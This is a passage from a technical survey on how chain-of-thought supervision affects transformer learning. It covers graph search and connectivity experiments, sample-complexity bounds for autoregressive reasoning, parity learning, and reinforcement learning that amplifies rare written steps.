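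In simple random graphs, the lookahead is usually 1 or 2. A model trained on these did poorly at a lookahead of 5, even though its training data included some such cases. The researchers then built a distribution with equal numbers of examples at every lookahead up to 20. They also removed giveaways, such as a start vertex that is the only one without incoming edges. After 883 million examples, a six-layer model was almost perfect on graphs of up to 41 vertices, including kinds it had not trained on. A model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 also handled 13 and 14, but nothing higher.

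To find out how the models did this, Saparov and colleagues altered individual attention weights and input tokens and traced the effects through the layers. The vector for each vertex seemed to store the set of vertices reachable from it, and each layer merged overlapping sets, which can double the distance covered. The models often merged smaller sets than they could have. They had more layers than they needed, so training didn't require them to use each one fully. This may be why the model trained on shorter lookaheads didn't generalize far beyond them.

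When eight-layer transformers were trained on 236 million examples, the share of training runs that succeeded fell towards zero as the maximum graph size increased. A lack of depth doesn't explain the failures, because eight layers that each double the distance searched could in principle cover 256 edges, far more than these graphs required. On graphs of up to 31 vertices, larger models did not reliably need fewer examples. All of these models were small, and Saparov and colleagues leave open whether much larger ones would behave differently.

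Roy and Saparov (2025), in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, found that graph size had almost the opposite effect on a different task. They trained each model on pairs of vertices from one fixed graph, labeled by whether a path leads from one to the other. The model had to infer the labels of other pairs without ever having the graph in its input. A larger graph therefore gives the model more facts about the same structure, whereas in the search task it makes every input longer.

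The models learned connectivity on grids, in which every edge increases one coordinate by one. A path from $u$ to $v$ exists exactly when no coordinate of $v$ is smaller than the same coordinate of $u$, so a model only has to find the coordinates and compare them. Grids with more dimensions were harder, and larger models did better on grids. Graphs made of many separate chains were difficult even for larger models, but with the number of chains fixed at ten, results improved as the chains became longer.

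Roy and Saparov suggest that separate chains are hard because they don't fit easily into a space with few dimensions. That can't be the whole reason, because any number of chains fits into two dimensions under their definition of a grid graph. For example, A→B→C can have the coordinates (1,4), (2,5) and (3,6), and D→E→F can have (4,1), (5,2) and (6,3). Both coordinates rise along each chain, but from any point in one chain to any point in the other, one coordinate rises and the other falls. The difficulty is probably in finding such coordinates by gradient descent.

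### Writing out a depth-first search

The written walks in the cycle task never involve a choice, but in most directed graphs a search can reach a dead end and have to turn back. Depth-first search moves to an unvisited neighbour whenever there is one and otherwise returns to the vertex it came from. With the edges a→b, a→c and c→d, a search from a to d might write "a, b, a, c, d".

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, ask how large a transformer must be to choose each move. They measure size as the number of heads times the width times the number of bits per value, which is how much information one layer of attention can deliver to one position. This measure differs from the number of weights, which grows like $N^2$ in either case for a graph with $N$ vertices.

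One layer has trouble finding the next vertex even when the current vertex has only one outgoing edge. The input lists the source and target of each edge as separate tokens. When the current vertex attends to a target token, that token doesn't yet contain information about its source, so attention can't pick out the right target. The layer has to deliver a summary of the whole list instead. A list of $M$ edges can encode $M$ arbitrary bits in its choice of targets, and the model must be able to recover any of them, so the summary needs on the order of $M$ bits (Theorem 3.3), which is on the order of $N^2$ for dense graphs.

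In a two-layer transformer, the first layer can copy each edge's source into the target token that follows it. The second layer then finds the edges that leave the current vertex. One of its heads gives unvisited neighbours a high score and cancels that score for visited ones, and another gives a lower score to the vertex the search came from. The search therefore backtracks only when the current vertex has no unvisited neighbours. The construction's size is of order $N \log N$ (Theorem 3.6). For 100 vertices, ignoring constants, this is about 660, compared with 10,000 for one layer.

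This advantage is specific to dense graphs. If the number of edges is proportional to $N$, as in the cycle task, the one-layer lower bound is also proportional to $N$, which is less than the size of the two-layer construction.

More layers let the model look ahead. A transformer with $k \geq 3$ layers can check whether a neighbour leads to the goal within a total of $1 + 2^{k-3}$ edges (Theorem 3.8). That is 2 edges for three layers, 9 for six and 129 for ten. In the example above, a three-layer model can detect that c leads directly to d, so it writes "a, c, d" and avoids the detour through b. Ma and Sojoudi point out that looking ahead does not guarantee a shorter search in the worst case, since the goal may be out of range until late in the search.

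### Learning the search from written traces

Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can find the two-layer solution. The training traces all come from one graph shape, in which a short chain leads to a hub with several neighbours. The search visits each neighbour in turn, returning to the hub after each one. The vertex names change from example to example, so the model can't memorise them. As training time $t$ increases, the loss over complete searches on every directed graph with $N$ vertices falls at least as fast as $t^{-(N-1)/N}$, up to a constant factor (Theorem 4.2).

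The model has little to learn in this set-up, which makes it less surprising that one graph shape is enough. The first layer is fixed, and so are the parts of the second layer that determine what attention copies. Training only adjusts which tokens the two heads attend to, and with the specially chosen starting weights, this means learning eight numbers.

In an experiment with 16 vertices, the researchers tested a transformer on 64,325 positions from searches on 300 random graphs. It was correct on most of them early in training, by about $t = 40$. The hardest were positions where the current vertex had an unvisited neighbour but also an edge back to the vertex the search had come from. The transformer took until about $t = 20{,}000$ to get these right, because both heads favour going back in such positions.

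Saparov and colleagues got less encouraging results when they trained whole transformers to write out a depth-first search. Each example contained a graph and part of the search, and the model predicted the next move. Three-layer models could learn this at every graph size they tested, so larger graphs did not require more layers, but learning still became harder as the graphs grew. With graphs of up to 35 vertices, larger models needed fewer examples but much more computation.

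They also split every move into two smaller decisions, first choosing a visited vertex with an unvisited neighbour, then choosing that neighbour. Four-layer models again had more trouble as the graphs grew, and making the models larger did not help. Steps that need few layers can therefore still be hard to learn, perhaps because the model has to find the relevant edges and visited vertices in a longer input.

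### Searching with vectors instead of tokens

In a continuous chain of thought, the model feeds its output vector back in as the next input without converting it to a token. A single vector can represent many vertices at once, so the model can follow several branches at the same time.

*Reasoning by Superposition* (2025) applies this to a directed graph with a starting vertex and two candidates, exactly one of which is reachable. After $c$ steps, the vector is a superposition, or weighted sum, of the vertices reachable within $c$ edges. At the end, the model picks the candidate with the stronger signal in that sum. The paper proves that a two-layer transformer can solve every such problem up to a fixed size if the number of vectors exceeds the graph's diameter (Theorem 1). The transformer's width must grow with the number of vertex names.

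This theorem shows only that suitable weights exist. A follow-up paper, *Emergence of Superposition* (2025), studies how training produces the superposition on the same task.

### One pass and step-by-step search compared

The ratio of depth to intermediate outputs varies widely between the constructions. The table compares them on a graph with 100 vertices in which the largest distance between connected vertices is 9.

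| | Single pass | Written depth-first search | Continuous chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Intermediate outputs | None | Up to 198 moves | 10 vectors |
| Layers if the largest distance is 99 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Intermediate outputs if the largest distance is 99 | None | Up to 198 moves | 100 vectors |
| Evidence about training | Standard transformers learn it from a billion suitable 20-vertex graphs | Proof with most of the model fixed; whole transformers struggle on larger graphs | Separate analysis of training |

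The single-pass construction handles undirected graphs and takes a full adjacency matrix as input, while the other two handle directed graphs and take a list of edges. The width of all three models also grows with the number of vertices or vertex names. Both facts complicate the comparison, in which a single pass appears to need by far the least computation because a few extra layers replace dozens of written moves.

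None of these theorems shows how many training graphs a transformer needs. Ye and colleagues analyse the gradient averaged over all random graphs, and Ma and Sojoudi analyse the loss averaged over all vertex names. Their results explain which solution training tends towards. No theorem for general graphs compares the number of examples needed with and without intermediate steps, as the parity theorems do.

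In the closest experimental comparison, Saparov and colleagues trained similar transformers to search graphs with and without writing out the moves. But the distributions of graphs differed, as did the number of layers and the largest graphs in the model-size experiments. Each example of written search also covers only one move, while a complete search takes many moves that all have to be correct. The results show that both kinds of search become harder to learn on larger graphs, but they don't show how much data writing out the moves saves.

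Abbe and colleagues found that written walks helped greatly in the cycle task, but this benefit may not carry over to graphs where a search has to choose between branches. In the October 2026 tests by Altabaa and colleagues, language models that answered immediately failed on reachability in larger graphs. GPT-5 with reasoning solved most of the tasks at sizes up to 128, and reachability was not among the listed exceptions. These results are good evidence that written steps help a trained model answer, but they don't measure how many training examples the steps save.

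## How many examples does step-by-step supervision save in principle?

Learning theory separates the information in the examples from the difficulty of using it by considering an ideal learner with unlimited computing time. Intermediate steps can save this learner many examples or almost none, depending on the task. But if each token is easy to predict, the number of examples it needs without the steps grows at most linearly with the length of the chain. An exponential gap like the one on parity must therefore come from something other than the information in the examples.

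### One next-token function, applied many times

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, set up the comparison that most later work uses. A next-token function $f$ takes a string of tokens and returns one more token. Starting from an input $x$, the learner's target applies $f$ a total of $T$ times and appends the result each time:

$$y_t = f(x\,y_1 y_2 \cdots y_{t-1}), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T.$$

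The tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ form the chain, and $y_T$ is the answer. The learner knows that the true function belongs to a class $\mathcal{F}$, but not which function it is. In end-to-end learning, each training example consists of $x$ and $y_T$. With CoT supervision, it consists of $x$ and the whole chain. In both cases, test error depends only on the final answer for new inputs.

Subset parity fits this framework. The length of the string so far determines which step comes next, so $f$ can add the right secret bit to the latest running parity. The chain length $T$ is $k$, and the class contains one function for each possible secret subset.

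The framework uses the same $f$ at every step, just as a language model uses the same weights for every token. Eran Malach's *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) allowed a different function at each step. The learner must then find $T$ functions, and Joshi and colleagues note that the number of examples it needs unavoidably grows in proportion to $T$.

### PAC learning and VC dimension

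The standard of success is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner must return a predictor that is wrong on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new inputs. This must hold for every input distribution and every true function in the class.

A function in a finite class $\mathcal{F}$ that is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs fits $m$ random examples with probability below $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. After about $(\log|\mathcal{F}| + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ examples, probably no such function in the class still fits. Each $f$ in $\mathcal{F}$ produces one mapping from inputs to answers, so the learner has at most $|\mathcal{F}|$ candidates, however long the chain is. Joshi and colleagues therefore get the same bound whether or not the examples include the steps (Theorem 3.1). For example, a model with $W$ 16-bit weights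 can represent at most $2^{16W}$ functions, so $\log_2|\mathcal{F}|$ is at most $16W$ whether the chain has ten tokens or a million.

Infinite classes need a different measure of size. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that a class can label in every possible way. Consider the rules that accept a number if it is at least $c$, for some threshold $c$. One number can get either label, but no rule accepts the smaller of two numbers and rejects the larger. The VC dimension is therefore 1, although there are infinitely many rules. If the VC dimension is $d$, ordinary yes/no learning takes a number of examples of order

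$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

From here on, $d$ is the VC dimension of the next-token class, and tokens are single bits unless stated otherwise.

### Learning from final answers alone

Joshi and colleagues prove that the VC dimension of the final answers is at most of order $dT$, and that some classes reach this limit. Without the steps, any of up to $2^T$ chains could have led to an answer, and taking the logarithm of that number gives the factor of $T$.

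Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, give a simple class with $d = 1$ that shows this growth. Every function in it has its own infinite sequence of bits. If the string so far is the beginning of that sequence, the function returns the sequence's next bit, and otherwise it returns 0. Suppose that the sequence starts with 000101 and that $T = 3$:

| Input | Chain | Answer |
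|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 0 1 | 1 |
| 00 | 0 1 0 | 0 |
| 000 | 1 0 1 | 1 |

The three answers are the fourth, fifth and sixth bits of the sequence. These bits can be anything, so the class can label the three inputs in every possible way, and the same is true of $T$ inputs for general $T$. A learner that gets only answers must see most of these inputs to predict well. But the chain for 000 contains all three answers, so one example with steps can replace $T$ examples without them.

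Hanneke and colleagues obtain almost any rate of growth between constant and linear by restricting where the sequence can contain a 1 (Theorem 2.2). The VC dimension of the answers is the largest number of permitted places among any $T$ consecutive places. If the permitted places are 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, or a shifted copy of this pattern, the VC dimension grows like $\sqrt{T}$. They also prove that no single measure of a class can both identify every case of slower-than-linear growth and give a slower-than-linear bound for it.

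For some classes, the number of examples needed stops growing once the chain is long enough. In a linear threshold class, the next bit is 1 if a weighted sum of the last $d$ bits reaches a threshold. There are infinitely many choices of weights, but they produce at most $2^{O(d^2)}$ different functions of $d$ bits. By the argument for finite classes, learning from answers takes at most on the order of $d^2$ examples, even when $dT$ is much larger.

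### Learning from whole chains

A chain of $T$ tokens gives the learner $T$ examples of the same next-token function $f$. Joshi and colleagues analyse a learner that returns any function that reproduces every training chain. Across $m$ chains, $f$ produces $mT$ tokens, and a class of VC dimension $d$ can assign them in at most $(emT/d)^d$ ways. This number grows polynomially in $T$ rather than exponentially, so the learner needs on the order of $d \log T$ examples, compared with up to $dT$ without the intermediate steps.

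It was not clear whether the remaining $\log T$ was necessary. In April 2026, Hanneke and colleagues removed it with a method that selects a few training chains and rebuilds a predictor from them. Their bound has an extra factor of $d^*$, the dual VC dimension, which can be exponentially larger than $d$. Other bounds without $T$ came from online learning, where the learner predicts each answer before seeing it. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) studies how the number of mistakes depends on the chain length. But a bound on mistakes can be infinite for classes that are easy to learn from random examples, including the simple rules with a threshold $c$.

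Li (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, settled the question by proving a bound of order $(d + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$, so the number of examples needed in the worst case does not grow with the length of the chain. No general bound can be better, because learning a one-token chain is ordinary binary classification, which already needs this many examples. The result also covers larger vocabularies, with $d$ replaced by the DS dimension, a generalisation of the VC dimension. It holds even when the learner has to get every token of the chain right.

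The proof could not simply show that the DS dimension stays the same when a function runs for many steps, because Li found a class in which it rises from 2 to at least 3. He introduced a related quantity, the parity dimension, which never rises in this way and is never larger than the DS dimension. (It takes its name from sums modulo 2 in its definition, not from the parity task.)

Li's learner is impractical because, for every new question, it builds a graph of all the combinations of chains that functions in the class could produce on the training inputs and that question. In *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*, Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026) reached the same optimal rate for binary tokens with a much simpler method.

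### Why a majority vote removes the factor of log T

Bagging, a standard technique from the 1990s, trains several predictors, each on a random sample drawn with replacement from the training set. In the version for chains, each predictor must reproduce every chain in its sample. The predictors then vote on each token, and the winning token is added to the input for the next vote.

A single predictor can need the extra factor because one wrong token makes the whole chain wrong. A chain with many steps has many places for a mistake that appears in no training chain, and an unlucky choice among the functions that fit the data will contain such a mistake. Li proved that for some classes and some ways of choosing among these functions, the error is of order $d \log T / m$ after $m$ examples.

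A majority vote produces a correct chain if most of the predictors are right at each step, even if they aren't the same ones every time. Suppose 16 predictors write a chain of 1,000 tokens and each is wrong at a different step. Each would fail alone, but at least 15 of the 16 vote for the correct token at every step, so the vote produces a perfect chain.

To make this precise, the proof considers the step in each chain where a predictor trained on a random sample is most likely to be wrong. This step depends on the data distribution but not on the particular training sample, so predicting it is an ordinary one-token learning problem, and the number of examples needed has no factor of $T$. If such predictors rarely fail at this step, their majority vote rarely fails at any step.

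The number of predictors grows only logarithmically with $T$. It is $\log_2(2T/\delta)$, rounded up, and at least 4. With $\delta = 0.05$, that is 16 predictors for 1,000 tokens and 26 for a million. The researchers also show how to replace the vote with a single function from the class, using additional unlabeled inputs. For vocabularies of more than two tokens, their bound is optimal up to a factor of the logarithm of the vocabulary size.

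| Result | Examples with steps, ignoring $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Joshi and colleagues | $d \log T$ | Any function that reproduces the training chains |
| Hanneke and colleagues | $d\,d^*$, up to log factors | Vote rebuilt from a few training chains |
| Li | $d$ | New graph for every question |
| Altabaa and colleagues | $d$ | Vote among about $\log T$ predictors |

The constants in the bagging proof multiply to more than 36,000, while the natural logarithm of a million is about 14. The theorem therefore shows how the number of examples grows, but it is no reason to expect a vote to beat a single model on chains of practical length.

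### What the bounds mean for transformers

The VC dimension of a transformer depends on its size and on how much text it can attend to. In *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) show that it is at most of order $LW\log(nW)$ for transformers with hard attention, $L$ layers, $W$ weights and inputs of $n$ tokens. Some of these transformers nearly reach this bound.

The factor of $\log n$ arises because the input can serve as a lookup table. If the table lists all 1,024 ten-bit strings, a weight that selects which entry the model reads can determine ten answers. A longer input holds a larger table, so the same weight can determine more answers.

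For training on chains of $T$ tokens, Yang and colleagues prove that on the order of $LW\log((n+T)W)$ examples are enough, up to the usual factors for accuracy and confidence. Choosing weights that fit every step achieves this, and teacher forcing is meant to find such weights. In the worst case, no other way of using the chains needs substantially fewer examples.

Their bound grows slowly with $T$, while Li's does not include $T$. The two are consistent because Li's bound depends on the dimension of the next-token class, which for transformers grows with the length of the text. In the construction for the lower bound, the model writes a lookup table as its chain. The table is the same whatever the correct answers are, so the learner can't infer anything about them from it, but it gives the model more ways to answer.

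These bounds are far too high to predict how many examples training takes in practice. For one layer and 6.5 million weights, $LW\log((n+T)W)$ is over 100 million even for very short texts, yet Wen and colleagues' transformers, which were about that size or larger, learned parity from 10,000 chains. The theorem has to cover the hardest function the architecture can compute, and running parities are among the easiest. It also doesn't apply to ordinary softmax attention, for which the best known upper bound on the VC dimension is polynomial in the length of the text instead of logarithmic. Yang and colleagues leave open how many examples transformers need without steps.

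### When generation is random

Language models usually pick each token at random from the probabilities they compute, so a training chain shows only one random draw at each step, not the probability behind it. Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026) study this case in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*. Their learner must estimate the probability that the final token is 1, and its error $\varepsilon$ is the extra logarithmic loss from its estimate.

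Some comparisons from the deterministic case no longer hold. In certain classes, learning from chains takes far more examples than learning a single step to the same accuracy, because small errors in the probabilities add up along the chain. In other classes it takes far fewer. For instance, if the first token can have any probability but every later token is 0, the answer is always 0, so learning to predict it takes no examples.

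General bounds are still possible if the accuracies differ. Learning from chains with error $\varepsilon$ never takes more examples than learning a single step with error $\varepsilon/T$. Without steps, the learner needs at most about $T/\varepsilon$ times as many examples as it would need with chains at a somewhat stricter accuracy. For an ideal learner, hiding the steps therefore increases the number of examples needed by at most a polynomial factor.

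Doron-Arad and colleagues also study a random version of the linear threshold class, in which a logistic function turns the weighted sum of the last $d$ bits into a probability. For chains of $d^2$ tokens, the learner needs about $d/\varepsilon$ examples with intermediate steps and $d^2/\varepsilon$ without them, up to logarithmic factors. With $d = 100$, the steps reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of roughly 100. Joshi and colleagues had found a similar gap between their bounds for the deterministic class but could not tell whether it was real.

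### How much a chain reveals

The bounds so far hold for the worst distribution of inputs, so they don't show how useful chains are for a particular task. In *CoT Information*, Altabaa and colleagues measure this directly. Let $h_\star$ be the true function, which produces both a chain and an answer. The CoT information at error level $\varepsilon$ is

$$\mathcal{I}(\varepsilon) = \inf_{h}\; -\log \Pr_x\big[\,h \text{ and } h_\star \text{ give the same chain and the same answer}\,\big],$$

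where $h$ ranges over the functions in the class $\mathcal{H}$ whose final answers are wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs. It describes the wrong function that is hardest to tell apart from the true one. Such a function fits $m$ training chains with probability at most $e^{-m\,\mathcal{I}(\varepsilon)}$, so for a finite class it is enough to have

$$m = \frac{\log|\mathcal{H}| + \log(1/\delta)}{\mathcal{I}(\varepsilon)}$$

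examples. Without steps, the denominator would be about $\varepsilon$. The ratio $\mathcal{I}(\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ is therefore roughly the number of ordinary examples that one example with steps is worth. It is never below 1. If the chain has nothing to do with the answer, the ratio is close to 1 for small $\varepsilon$, and if every chain spells out the whole function, $\mathcal{I}$ is infinite and one example is enough. The researchers also prove that at least $\log(1/\delta)/\mathcal{I}(\varepsilon)$ examples are necessary to rule out that hardest alternative.

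They tested the formula on finite automata, simple machines that move between a few states as they read a string and accept it if they end in a particular state. The chain was the list of states visited. Two automata can give the same answer on nearly all strings but pass through different states on most of them, so seeing the states makes the automata easier to tell apart. For random strings of ten symbols, the formula predicted a saving of about 600-fold when the learner had to make no errors. In 500 trials at each sample size, the actual saving was between 100-fold and 1,000-fold. Most of the information came from the early states, and showing later ones added progressively less.

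The saving was much smaller for a linear threshold rule that used the last 8 bits and ran for 16 steps. The formula predicted a saving of about 6-fold, and the measured saving was about 5-fold. In both experiments, the learner picked at random from all the functions that fit the data, which was possible only because the classes were small. The results therefore reflect the information in the chains, without any effect from gradient descent.

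Chains can also mislead a learner if no function in its class reproduces them. Altabaa and colleagues describe a case in which some function gets every answer right but every function gets every chain wrong. All the functions then make the same number of errors on the full examples (chain plus answer), so a learner that only minimises those errors can't identify the good function. It would do better to ignore the chains.

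### Parity for an ideal learner

Suppose each answer is the parity of 4 secretly chosen bits out of 30 random bits. There are 27,404 wrong choices of 4 bits, and each fits $m$ answers with probability $2^{-m}$. The probability that at least one wrong choice fits all $m$ answers is therefore at most $27{,}404 \times 2^{-m}$, which falls below 10% at 19 examples.

With running parities, the learner can look for each secret bit separately, because two successive parities reveal the value of the bit added between them. A wrong input position matches that value in all $m$ examples with probability $2^{-m}$, and there are 29 wrong positions at each of 4 steps. The probability that any wrong position matches is therefore at most $116 \times 2^{-m}$, which is below 10% with 11 examples.

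| Learner (90% confidence, 30 input bits) | 4 secret bits | 15 secret bits |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, answers only | 19 | 31 |
| Gaussian elimination, answers only | 34 | 34 |
| Ideal, running parities | 11 | 13 |

The figures for answers alone could not be much lower. Each answer is a single bit, so any learner needs at least 15 examples to identify the subset with this confidence when there are 4 secret bits, and at least 28 when there are 15.

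The CoT information formula does not capture the saving from running parities. Replacing one secret position with a wrong one gives a subset whose whole chain matches the true chain on half of all inputs, as often as its answer alone matches. So $\mathcal{I}$ is $\log 2$ with or without steps, and for 4 secret bits the bound is 19 examples in both cases. The formula treats every wrong subset as if it were as hard to rule out as the one most similar to the true subset. But a subset with several wrong positions usually produces a chain that differs from the true one much more often, and the argument that takes one step at a time uses this.

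The ideal learner's saving grows with the size of the problem. For 500 secret bits out of 1,000, it needs about 1,000 examples without steps and 23 with them. The number of examples grows linearly without steps and logarithmically with them, so neither growth rate is exponential. By contrast, the statistical query estimate for learning without steps is proportional to the number of possible subsets, which is already 155 million for 15 secret bits out of 30.

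The exponential gap on parity is therefore computational. A few dozen answers are enough to determine the secret subset of 30 bits, and the intermediate steps mainly help gradient descent find it.

### When steps make learning computationally feasible

Gaussian elimination learns parity efficiently without steps, so noiseless parity can't be used to show that steps help every efficient algorithm. Joshi and colleagues prove such a result for linear thresholds. When the learner sees whole chains, each token gives a linear inequality that the unknown weights must satisfy. Finding suitable weights is a linear programming problem, solvable in polynomial time. The same approach works for any class in which it is easy to find a function that fits a set of next-token examples, because $m$ chains of $T$ steps provide $mT$ such examples (Theorem 3.6).

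Without the chains, the inequalities involve tokens that the learner can't see. A linear threshold function that runs for enough steps can imitate any constant-depth circuit of threshold gates, if the input is suitably encoded. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, such as the hardness of breaking RSA, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these circuits even slightly better than guessing, so none can learn the linear threshold class from final answers (Theorem 4.4). An ideal learner would need at most about $d^2$ examples for the same task, so the obstacle is again computation.

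According to Joshi and colleagues, Malach had already shown that chains make a very general kind of learning feasible. The chain lists the output of every gate in a circuit, as in the proof of Wies and colleagues for recurrent networks, so the learner can find each gate's threshold function separately. But Malach's version needs more examples as the running time grows, because every step has its own function.

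Joshi and colleagues show for Turing machines that when every step uses the same function, the number of examples needed can depend on the length of the program instead of its running time. A machine with $S$ states that reads a 0, a 1 or a blank has a table of $3S$ rules, each with $6S$ possible entries. There are about $2 \times 10^{53}$ such machines with ten states, so by the bound for finite classes, roughly 2,500 examples are enough for 90% accuracy with 90% confidence, regardless of how many steps the machine runs.

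The number of examples needed is the same with and without chains. A learner with only the answers would have to search through the possible machines, and no general shortcut is known. If the chain records the state, the symbol written and the movement at each step, the learner can replay the computation and copy each rule into a table as it appears.

Doron-Arad and colleagues find a similar divide when generation is random. If noisy parity is as hard as researchers believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn their logistic class from final answers, even to a fixed accuracy, but one can learn it from whole chains. As with linear thresholds, the efficient learner in the proof is an algorithm designed for the class, so the result doesn't show that gradient descent on a transformer would succeed.

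## Can the saving be kept without full written steps?

Most results so far assume that every training example contains the steps and that the model writes them out whenever it answers. Neither assumption is necessary for parity. If only a small share of the examples contain steps, reinforcement learning can still train the model to use them reliably. A curriculum that gradually hides the steps can teach a deeper model to answer without writing them. But both methods start from labelled steps, and learning from correct answers alone works only under much narrower conditions.

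### When few examples show the steps

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, train transformers on a mix of long and short examples of full parity. A long example continues the input with all the running parities, and a short one with only the answer. For the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the long continuation is 1, 0, 0, 1 and the short one is 1, each followed by an end marker. The share of long examples, $p$, represents how often ordinary text includes every step of solving a hard problem.

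The models first learn to predict the next token. When 75% of the examples are long, they soon compute the parity correctly. When 25% are long, they still do no better than guessing after 50,000 updates on 256 fresh examples each (12.8 million in total). For 25-bit inputs, the models start to succeed when the share of long examples, $p$, reaches about $1/3$.

These results are for greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. If a program instead samples tokens according to their probabilities, the same models write a long response about a fraction $p$ of the time, and those responses are correct. The other responses are short guesses, half of which are right. The accuracy is therefore

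$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2},$$

or 62.5% for $p = 0.25$. The models have learned the steps but don't use them often enough.

The threshold of $1/3$ comes from the first two tokens. A long continuation always begins by repeating the first input bit, while a short one begins with the answer, which matches that bit half the time. If the first token does match, the probability that the continuation is long is

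$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p},$$

which is above one half only if $p > 1/3$. Below the threshold, greedy decoding writes the first input bit and stops, and that bit is unrelated to the parity.

The failure is therefore partly due to decoding. With $p = 0.25$, a sample is more likely to be right than wrong on every input, so a majority vote over about 100 samples should be right about 99% of the time.

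### How reward makes long responses more common

In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. STaR, the simplest of the three algorithms that Tsilivis and colleagues test, keeps the correct responses and trains the model on them as new examples.

Suppose the model writes 1,000 responses with $p = 0.25$. About 250 are long and correct, and about 375 are short and correct by luck. Long responses make up 40% of the correct ones, so after one round of training the model writes long responses 40% of the time, which is above the threshold. In general, each round changes $p$ to $2p/(1+p)$, which doubles the odds of a long response. The model passes the threshold after three rounds if it starts at 10%, six if it starts at 1%, and nine if it starts at 0.1%.

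With 50 input bits and $p = 0.25$, reinforcement learning raised greedy accuracy from chance to 100% using a tiny fraction of the samples that next-token training had used. The median response grew from 1 token to 50. All three algorithms worked, usually even when the reward checked only the final answer. The exception was STaR with an answer-only reward and a high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. When reinforcement learning began before the model had learned the steps well enough, responses became longer but not reliably correct.

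Long examples made up a small share of the data in these experiments, but each run still included hundreds of thousands of them. When they made up 10% of the examples, 20,000 updates of next-token training (about 512,000 long examples) were enough preparation for reinforcement learning. At 5%, 20,000 updates (about 256,000 long examples) were not reliably enough, and 50,000 updates (about 640,000) worked more often. The absolute number of long examples may therefore matter more than their share. The experiments don't show how few labelled chains would have been enough.

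Tsilivis and colleagues also compared the number of samples needed with and without reinforcement learning on inputs of 6 to 12 bits. The gap seemed to grow exponentially with the number of bits. The evidence is weak at 12 bits, where only one of three runs succeeded with next-token training alone. Next-token training alone never succeeded on larger inputs, so the gap could not be measured there.

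Their theorems concern a simpler model with a separate linear predictor for each output position. After the first position, each predictor can also use the product of the latest token and any input bit, which is all it needs to extend a running parity. Theorem 1 shows that next-token training produces the same behaviour as in the transformers, including the threshold of $1/3$. Theorem 2 shows that STaR then reaches perfect greedy accuracy after a number of rounds proportional to

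$$\log\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

Total training is polynomial in the number of input bits, $d$, as long as $p$ shrinks no faster than some fixed power of $1/d$. For example, if one in every $d^2$ examples is long, then 50-bit inputs have one long example in 2,500, and the doubling rule gives eleven rounds.

The theorem is less general than the experiments in two ways. Its predictors can't represent the parity of many bits in one step, so they could never learn from the short examples, whereas a transformer could in principle. Its reward also depends on the whole response, so a long response counts as correct only if every running parity is right. This probably makes little difference, because nearly all long responses are correct by the time reinforcement learning begins.

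The same pattern appeared when small transformers learned to multiply, with a threshold close to one half. The threshold is probably higher than for parity because the first token of a multiplication response shows whether the response is long or short. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy quickly if the model had learned something from the long examples. But with 7-digit numbers and 10% long examples, none of the three runs learned the long format, and reinforcement learning could not correct this.

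### What happens without any demonstrations

If $p$ is zero, the reward has nothing to amplify. A model that writes 50 random bits produces the correct chain of running parities about once in $10^{15}$ attempts. A reward for the final answer doesn't single out that chain, because half of all random chains end in the right bit. Abbe and colleagues' theorem on agnostic scratchpads describes the same difficulty for a version of the cycle task.

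Hints can close part of this gap. In *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025), the model receives the beginning of a worked solution and must complete it, and the hint gradually gets shorter during training. This method succeeded on a chain of parities in which every step adds two new bits, where ordinary fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning failed. The hints come from labelled chains, so the method still needs demonstrations but makes better use of them.

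Rewarding only the final answer can be enough when some questions are easy. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies graphs made of two separate chains of $n$ vertices. Given a starting vertex, the model has to find the end of its chain. It writes one vertex after another until it reaches the end of either chain, and gets a reward if that end is correct.

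At the start, the model is somewhat more likely to follow an edge forward than backward, but it also jumps to other parts of the graph. After such a jump, it is equally likely to finish at either end. Suppose each step goes forward with probability 60%. From three edges away, the model walks straight to the correct end in 22% of attempts, so making forward steps slightly more likely would noticeably increase the reward. From 30 edges away, it does so in about two of every ten million attempts. Nearly every attempt includes a jump, so the model reaches the correct end about half the time, and small changes in the weights hardly affect the reward.

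Their theorems make this contrast precise for a one-layer transformer with linear attention:

- If a fixed share $c$ of the training questions start within a constant distance of the end, the model learns to step forward with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ from any distance (Theorem 2). The training time is of order $n^2/(c\,\varepsilon^2)$. The proof also requires the remaining questions to start far from the end, which seems unnecessary in experiments.
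- If every question requires at least a fixed fraction of $n$ steps, the model's behaviour stays almost unchanged for a time exponential in $n$ (Theorem 3).

The analysis assumes exact gradients and training of only the attention matrix. A more important assumption is that the model is initially more likely to take forward steps, so it already takes useful steps some of the time. The theorem explains how rewards can turn this weak tendency into a reliable method, but not where the tendency comes from.

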